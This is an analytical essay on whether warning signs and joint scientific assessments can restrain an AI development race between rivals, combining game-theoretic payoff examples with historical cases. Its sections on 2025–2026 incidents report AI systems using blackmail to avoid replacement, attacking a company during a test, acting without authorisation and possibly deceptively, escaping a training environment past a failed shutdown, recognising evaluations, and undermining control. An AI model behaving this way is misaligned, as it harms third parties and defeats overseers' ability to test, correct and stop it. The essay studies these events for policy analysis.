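A player can hold back because it expects new evidence. Suppose a player puts the risk at 8 percent and is sure to win if it deploys now, so that deploying now is worth 2 to it. A safety test is under way that would show a warning sign 60 percent of the time if alignment is hard and 20 percent of the time if it is easy. The chance of a warning sign is 23 percent. If one appeared, the player would raise its risk estimate to 21 percent, hold back and get 0. Otherwise, its estimate would fall to 4.2 percent and deploying would be worth 5.8. If the delay doesn't reduce these payoffs and the rival holds back, waiting for the result is worth 4.5 on average, more than twice as much as deploying now.

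However, the rival may deploy before the test is finished. The player then gets −10.9, so it should wait only if it thinks the chance of this is below about 16 percent. Economists call the value of keeping a decision open a real option. Tan cites a 2002 finding by the economist Helen Weeds that enough uncertainty can lead competing firms to delay together, like marathon runners who keep pace with each other and put off the sprint. He thinks a winner-take-all prize destroys most of this value. In the example, that happens only if the rival is fairly likely to move soon, so better information about the rival makes it easier to wait and learn more about the technology.

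Waiting is also worthwhile only if research can answer the question. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives two cases in which it could. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers worked out exactly what went wrong. American aviation investigators know so much about each crash that fatal accidents happen less than once in twenty million flight hours. When an AI system does something that nobody predicted, its developers often can't explain it that precisely. The accident then raises the perceived risk without showing how to lower it, and a player that doesn't expect a remedy has less reason to pause.

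### How rivals reacted to earlier alarms

In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Each leader was frightened and could see that the other was too. Within eight months the two governments had agreed to set up a direct communications line, and within ten months they had signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

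The 1963 test ban had causes besides the Cuban missile crisis. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating about tests since 1958, and radioactive fallout had alarmed the public even longer. The treaty left out underground tests because the three governments could not agree on inspections. The arms race also continued, with decades of underground testing and a Soviet nuclear stockpile that grew more than tenfold by 1986. The measures the rivals agreed on quickly were either useful to both, like the hotline, or easy to verify from a distance.

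American power companies and Soviet officials reacted very differently to the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a reactor partly melted but released little radiation. By December, the American companies had founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. People in the industry said that each company was a hostage of all the others, since another accident anywhere could ruin the whole business. American companies also stopped ordering reactors, but they had already been cancelling orders for about five years because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. Soviet officials tended to blame capitalist companies for putting profit before safety, an explanation that gave them no reason to worry about their own reactors.

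In 1975 a Soviet reactor near Leningrad, of the same type as those later built at Chernobyl, had an accident that revealed dangerous features of the design. Operators at other plants did not learn the lessons. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers at first accepted a Soviet account that mostly blamed the operators. In 1992 they revised their view and attributed the accident much more to the design.

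Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention that obliges them to notify one another of nuclear accidents. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed its plants. France continued building reactors, and the Soviet Union modified its other Chernobyl-type reactors and kept running them. The accident made countries share information and correct faults, but most of those that wanted nuclear power kept it.

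The microbiologists' 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research is a more encouraging case, because it began without an accident. The American government issued safety rules in June 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, apparently without harm, as experience suggested that the hazards were smaller than people had feared.

But the conditions for restraint were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, they depended on the same public funders, and the pause lasted only months. Nobody expected whoever finished first to dominate the others. Restraint failed where states saw a military advantage. During those same years the Soviet Union was using genetic engineering in a secret biological weapons programme, although it had signed a treaty banning such weapons.

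### The incidents of 2026

In June 2025 Anthropic reported tests in which models from several companies used blackmail in fictional workplaces, often to avoid being replaced. No leading company announced a pause in response. The scenarios were artificial, so a sceptic could think the result almost as likely if alignment is easy as if it is hard.

The incidents of 2026 affected real organisations. In July, OpenAI models undergoing a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Liu (刘, 2026) recounts the aftermath in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins during its own tests. In early August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the newest models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine evaluation, and that some of their behaviour might have been deceptive. By September, Anthropic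 counted four incidents, Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny*. Because two developers had similar trouble and an outside body saw it too, the problem is hard to blame on one careless company.

OpenAI did slow some of its training. On August 18 it said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. On September 16 it published six more reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour and began a new process for staff to report safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

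Four days later a research model got out of a restricted training environment. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but an automatic shutdown failed, and a person had to stop the run. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models. The company said it would resume only when confident of additional safeguards and that it expected to pause again in future. It announced the pause on September 25 and resumed on October 1, after fixing the flaws it had found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It plans to retrain the model involved from scratch.

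These are clear cases of a developer slowing down because of what its systems did, but they are weaker evidence that fear of catastrophe restrains a race. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the August slowdown was also a response to signs that a coming model called Astra might cross a cybersecurity threshold in the company's own safety rules. Both pauses were short. Unlike the shared disaster in Tan's model, the damage fell largely on OpenAI itself, which faces a Senate investigation and has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company would want to avoid these consequences even if it put the risk of extinction at zero.

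Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. Cailian Press (财联社) called such announcements the latest fashion among American AI companies for showing off what their models can do (*OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？*, 2026). Liu reports a suspicion that safety pauses could be used to hide training runs that had gone badly, which outsiders could not easily detect. Outside scrutiny has since improved a little. In a pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

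The incidents may have had more effect on what company leaders were willing to propose, including Amodei's call to slow down. But no arrangement for slowing down together was ready, and TechSpot reports that Altman's support for the call helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Nordqvist adds that researchers who agree about the risk can still disagree about whether to keep building, because they differ over the benefits, the safeguards, and whether one laboratory's restraint would slow the others.

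### Attacks by people are different evidence

Some alarming events involving AI are weak evidence about how hard alignment is. If a criminal tells a model to break into a network and it does, the model has done what its user wanted. That is about equally likely whether alignment is hard or easy, so a player whose estimate was 5 percent should keep it at about 5 percent. At most, the event shows that the developer's safeguards against misuse failed.

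The difference matters because misuse has been growing quickly. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies and a 2025 operation in which human attackers used Anthropic's coding agent to do most of the work. In autumn 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents. The Hugging Face attack is a mixed case because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, so they were supposed to attack something, but not a real company.

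Misuse can still change the game in another way. A government might slow down to keep dangerous tools away from criminals, but it might just as easily speed up. Anthropic argued after the 2025 operation that the same abilities that make its model useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. A government that accepts this argument has a reason to want the best model before its rivals do.

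Neither Washington nor Beijing slowed down after the summer's incidents. Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. He and Xi had just agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, which could at least let each country learn of accidents in the other. But if one government blamed a careless company and the other blamed the technology, they would still see different payoffs from racing.

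## Can a joint scientific assessment bring rivals' beliefs together?

If the United States and China use their new channel for reporting AI incidents, both governments will hear about the same accidents but may still draw opposite conclusions. Governments asked scientists from many countries to jointly review the evidence on climate change and the ozone layer and publish their findings. Several groups now do similar work on AI.

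### Pooling what each side knows

Developers learn about danger mostly from their own systems, and they often keep what they learn to themselves. Suppose two players both put the risk at 2 percent. Each then has its own alarming incident, of a kind that is three times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. As in the previous section's example, each player raises its estimate to 5.8 percent. With the usual payoffs (10 for winning, −4 for losing and −90 for disaster), the catastrophe threshold is 10 percent, so each would still break an unenforced pause. If each also knew about the other's incident, and the incidents had separate causes, both would put the risk at 15.5 percent and a pause could hold.

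Pooling the evidence doesn't help if either side thinks the other fabricated its half. Even if both believe the result, each must also expect the other to act on it. At 15.5 percent, a player should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 52 percent likely to pause. Two governments could read the same secret report and both race, because neither knows whether the other has read it or taken it seriously. The result has to be common knowledge, as Abraham and colleagues recommended. A public launch that both governments attend achieves this better than two private briefings.

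### When shared evidence should end a disagreement

A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before seeing any private evidence. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. This is true even if each has evidence the other has never seen.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that the first person's estimate is a and the second's is b. In every situation consistent with this common knowledge, the first person's private evidence leads to the estimate a, so their probability across all these situations must also be a. By the same reasoning, the second person's must be b. Since the two share a prior, their probabilities across these situations are the same, so a equals b.

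In the example, exchanging honest estimates would be enough. Suppose an incident has a 60 percent chance of happening if alignment is hard and a 20 percent chance if it is easy. A player that had no incident would lower its estimate of the chance that alignment is hard from 2 to 1 percent, while a player that had one would raise it to 5.8 percent. A player that announces 5.8 percent therefore reveals that it had an incident, and if both announce 5.8 percent, both move to 15.5 percent.

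If only one of them had an incident, their estimates would meet at about 3 percent. That is below the 3.2 percent at which Deadlock ends, so the player that was at 5.8 percent, and would have accepted a well-monitored pause, would no longer want one.

Exchanging estimates doesn't always reveal the evidence behind them. Suppose two coins are tossed, and two people each see a different one and estimate the chance that the coins match. Each says 50 percent whatever they saw, so they agree but learn nothing from each other. If they told each other what they saw, they would know whether the coins matched. Scientists on a joint panel therefore need to exchange evidence as well as conclusions.

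The theorem doesn't apply to people with different priors. The same evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so people who start far apart can stay far apart, as the worried and sceptical groups did in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. But rivals can keep a pause without agreeing on the risk. Suppose one starts at 20 percent and the other at 2 percent, and an assessment gives them evidence that is 5.5 times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is not. They move to 58 percent and just over 10 percent. The gap in percentage points has grown, but both are now above the catastrophe threshold. To cross it, someone who started at 0.12 percent, the sceptics' median, would need evidence more than 90 times as likely if alignment is hard.

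### Why a rival's warning counts for little

Aumann's theorem also assumes that people report their estimates honestly, and rivals have a reason not to. Whatever a player believes about the risk, it is better off if the other holds back. A player who puts the risk at 2 percent expects 1.14 if both race and 8 if it races alone. A player who puts it at 20 percent expects −15.6 if both race and 0 if both pause. Both would like their rival to believe that alignment is hard, the first in order to win and the second in order to prevent a race. Since both would give the same warning, the rival can't tell from the warning which kind of player gave it.

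Suppose a player whose estimate is 5.8 percent hears that its rival has had an incident too. If the player is sure the report is true, its estimate rises to 15.5 percent. If it thinks a rival with nothing to report would invent an incident half the time, its estimate rises only to 7.5 percent. The estimate crosses the catastrophe threshold only if the player thinks such a rival would invent an incident less than about 23 percent of the time.

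A government's safety findings about a rival's AI models can easily look like advertising for its own country's models. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much easier to hijack than American ones. The commerce secretary presented the report as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The tests may have been sound, but a Chinese official had good reason to suspect them.

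DeepSeek had published its models for anyone to download, so Chinese researchers could run similar tests themselves. A test that either side can repeat is the best way to overcome distrust, because neither has to take the other's word for the result. But the most capable models are usually not available to download. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. For models that can't be downloaded, they describe a "double-blind" arrangement in which the tester can't copy the model and the developer can't see the tests. Such arrangements are possible, but engineers still have to build efficient ones.

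Repeating a test also doesn't help if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. According to Casper and Mindermann, one Claude model recognised tests so often that the evaluation company Apollo Research could not treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment.

Joint authorship lets a government that distrusts foreign scientists ask its own scientists, who worked on the report, whether the findings are sound. However, the authors can pool only the evidence they have. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A panel without access to company records may give both sides a fair summary of public information but miss the incidents that would change their minds.

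A neutral host can keep either rival from controlling the agenda and gives scientists somewhere to meet when their governments are on bad terms, but it can't make companies hand over evidence. If scientists from both countries designed a test in a third country and each group then ran it at home, they would combine the advantages of all these remedies.

### Who takes part

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report to give them a shared understanding of what advanced AI can do and the risks it poses. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and drew on 100 experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second. Experts nominated by governments comment on drafts, but the writers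 decide what goes in and make no policy recommendations.

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in 2025 to document where scientists agree and disagree about AI, also without prescribing policy. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations (2026) announced that the panel had published its preliminary report in July 2026 and plans a full one for 2027.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings, held without a government mandate, at which leading scientists agree on joint statements about extreme risks. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. The Singapore Consensus sets priorities for technical safety research and came out of conferences that Singapore hosted in 2025 and 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to its second edition.

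National AI institutes formed a network in November 2024 and began testing the same models together to compare their methods. In an early test of one of Meta's downloadable models, they found that seemingly small differences in method could affect the results.

| Body | American participation | Chinese participation |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Government, companies and academics | Government and academics |
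| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Companies and academics, but the government declined to back it | Government and academics |
| UN scientific panel | Two members, but the government voted against the panel | Two members, and the government voted for the panel |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists | Scientists |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Companies and academics | Companies, academics and a state research academy |
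| Network of national AI institutes | Government institute, a founding member | Not a founding member |

The American government has become less involved. It commented on drafts of the 2026 safety report but declined to endorse the final version. The General Assembly approved the UN panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts that when governments met in Geneva in July to discuss AI, the White House sent an adviser who emphasised adoption and economic growth. If the American government is also less worried than the Chinese government, as their public statements suggest, then the government whose beliefs matter most for a pause is pulling back from these assessments.

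China's government has taken part more readily, but its companies have been less involved. American developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reviewed the 2026 safety report, but no leading Chinese developer did. The Singapore Consensus comes closest to filling that gap, with contributors from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group as well as the main American companies. It also highlights areas where competitors can cooperate while giving up little, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information about aircraft.

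### What these bodies conclude about loss of control

The International AI Safety Report is the most explicit about disagreement. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They write that some experts find this implausible, while others think it could lead to human extinction. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about how capable AI will become, whether it will tend to act against people's intentions, and how widely people will deploy it. They give no probability. The 2025 edition described a similar range of opinion, so another year of evidence and joint work had not visibly narrowed it.

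In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because AI agents could not work on their own for long enough. In July OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a security test. Nobody permanently lost control of them, but a government that relied on the February assessment would have been badly prepared for that summer. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double about two or three times between annual reports.

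The United Nations panel wrote more bluntly that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is growing evidence of AI agents violating their instructions. Its examples of subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions include jobs, the environment and biological weapons, but not loss of control. The members broadly agreed on the report without each endorsing every point, so a sceptical government can't tell which members had doubts about what it said on loss of control.

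Casper and Mindermann set out to record points of broad consensus, which leaves less room for dissent. They say AI systems have begun to use limited abilities to undermine control, for instance to avoid being replaced, but that these abilities are still not enough for a full loss of control. They call assessing the risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

The International Dialogues went further at their 2024 meeting in Venice, where scientists warned that loss of human control could be catastrophic for all of humanity, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. A statement described in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* adds that AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. These statements are good evidence that prominent Chinese and Western scientists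 can agree about the danger, but weak evidence about scientists in general, because people who doubt the danger are unlikely to attend or sign.

The four groups' opinions are also not independent of one another. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the Singapore steering committee and signs the Dialogues' statements. Yao belongs to three of the four groups. The UN panel and the Singapore authors repeatedly cite the International AI Safety Report. A government that has read one of these documents should therefore change its estimate much less after reading the others, and a government that distrusts Bengio may dismiss them all.

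The early joint exercises by national institutes covered subjects such as general knowledge, fraud and data leaks, but barely addressed loss of control. Future exercises could try to identify a dangerous level of capability, which the written reports have not done. This might help more than estimating an overall probability of disaster, because groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments usually avoided disaster when they knew where the tipping point was and failed when they didn't. Casper and Mindermann call for research into clear red lines of this kind, but Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to know where to draw them.

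### What earlier assessments achieved

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the usual model for an AI panel. Scientists write its reports, and government delegates approve the summaries line by line. This slows the reports and makes their findings more cautious, but a government can't easily disown a sentence it has approved. In 1995, over objections from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, the delegates approved the finding that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". By 2021 they had accepted that human influence was unequivocal.

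Yet by 2023 the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 percent higher than in 1990. They might have been even higher without the IPCC. But even after agreeing on the facts, countries were still in the prisoner's dilemma that Barrett describes.

Scientists had more success with the ozone layer. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals suspected of destroying ozone. In early March 1988 the head of DuPont, the largest producer, told American senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone was thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and that CFCs were the main cause of the hole over Antarctica. Within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop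 making CFCs, one of the clearest cases of an assessment changing a company's conduct.

DuPont was also developing substitutes to sell, so it would lose less by stopping than a company with nothing else to offer. From 1989 the Protocol had permanent assessment panels, one of which included industry experts and studied technology and economics. That panel told governments how quickly they could replace CFCs and at what cost, and in 1990 the governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely. An AI panel could similarly estimate the safety tax as well as the risk. Rivals who learned that careful development would delay them by three months instead of three years might take more care even if they were no more worried about the risk.

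Research on nuclear winter shows how two hostile powers can check each other's science. In 1983 Carl Sagan and other American scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause severe global cooling. Soviet researchers ran their own climate model, adapted from an American one, and also found severe cooling. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that such models had been a great stimulus to act, which is some evidence that the research influenced him, though he also had economic and political reasons to want arms cuts. But American intelligence analysts suspected Moscow of using the research as propaganda, and the Reagan administration saw no reason to change its policy. By 1986 newer calculations pointed to milder cooling.

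Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) describes a slower kind of influence. Around 1960 a small group of American scientists and strategists developed the idea that enemies could make each other safer by limiting certain weapons. They first persuaded officials in Washington, then spread the idea to the Soviet Union through scientific conferences and official negotiations. As late as 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument that missile defences would speed up the arms race, but in 1972 his government signed a treaty limiting those defences. Soviet leaders may have come to accept the argument, or they may have feared that the United States would build better defences.

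Adler's case is encouraging for AI because the experts had no nuclear war to study and relied mostly on theory. But the American experts had to convince their own government before they could influence the Soviet one, and the scientists on today's AI panels have not convinced Washington.

There is little evidence that joint assessments of AI have changed anyone's beliefs or conduct. China's safety framework of September 2024 warned that AI might try to seize control from people, six months after Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on red lines at a Dialogue in Beijing. The Dialogue may have influenced the framework, but Chinese officials could have taken the idea from many other sources. A panel could test its influence by asking its members and the officials it advises for probability estimates before and after its work, but none of these bodies has published such figures.

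### What an honest assessment could undo

An honest joint assessment can find that the risk is low, although people who propose such assessments usually expect them to support restraint. Suppose two players both put the risk at 12 percent and are keeping a pause. They commission a study that has a 60 percent chance of raising an alarm if alignment is hard and a 20 percent chance if it is easy. The overall chance of an alarm is only about 25 percent. If there is no alarm, both estimates fall to 6.4 percent and the pause breaks down, as in the earlier example of good news. Ending the pause is the right decision if the risk really is negligible, but players who care about keeping a pause have some reason not to commission the study.

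When rivals disagree, both may welcome the same study. Suppose one player's estimate is 20 percent and the other's is 2 percent. The worried player thinks there is a 28 percent chance that the study will raise an alarm, and expects it to raise the rival's estimate, on average, from 2 to 2.3 percent. The unworried player puts the chance of an alarm at 21 percent and expects the worried player's estimate to fall, on average, from 20 to 17.7 percent. Each expects the evidence to move the other's estimate toward its own, which may make an assessment easier to negotiate than a pause.

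Rivals that agreed completely about the risk would still have different values, so one that cares more about winning might still race. The UN panel can do little about this because the General Assembly excluded military uses of AI from the panel's work. The panel can tell governments how they might lose control of AI, but not whether winning would bring the military advantage that many of them are racing for.

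Pooling evidence can also help a rival catch up. Suppose a leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, and sharing what it knows about its systems would reduce that to 50 percent. If the leader puts the risk at 5 percent, it expects a payoff of 2.34 from continuing to race and 0 from a pause, so it has no reason to share. If it puts the risk at 20 percent, it expects −12.2 from racing if it keeps its lead and −15.6 if it loses it. It should then share if it thinks sharing has more than about a 22 percent chance of causing a pause that would not otherwise happen.

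In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager suggest that this kind of sharing could be the basis for an agreement. They draw on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them and received help with civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides some of that help and teaches countries to run their reactors safely. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though the protection of nuclear-armed allies also explains some of that restraint.

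Stafford and Trager explain why a laggard in an AI race might refuse the leader's offer to pay it to stay out. Once the leader was far enough ahead, the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would stop paying. If the leader paid the full sum in advance, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal. Such a pact can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when the prize for winning is large, it works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is too far behind can't force the leader to make a deal.

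The laggard's growing capability therefore holds the pact together. It is also the main danger. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty argue that civilian assistance helped to spread weapons technology, and with AI it may be even harder to separate knowledge that is safe to share from knowledge that isn't. A reactor is at least a different machine from a bomb, whereas a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it more useful both as a product and as a weapon.
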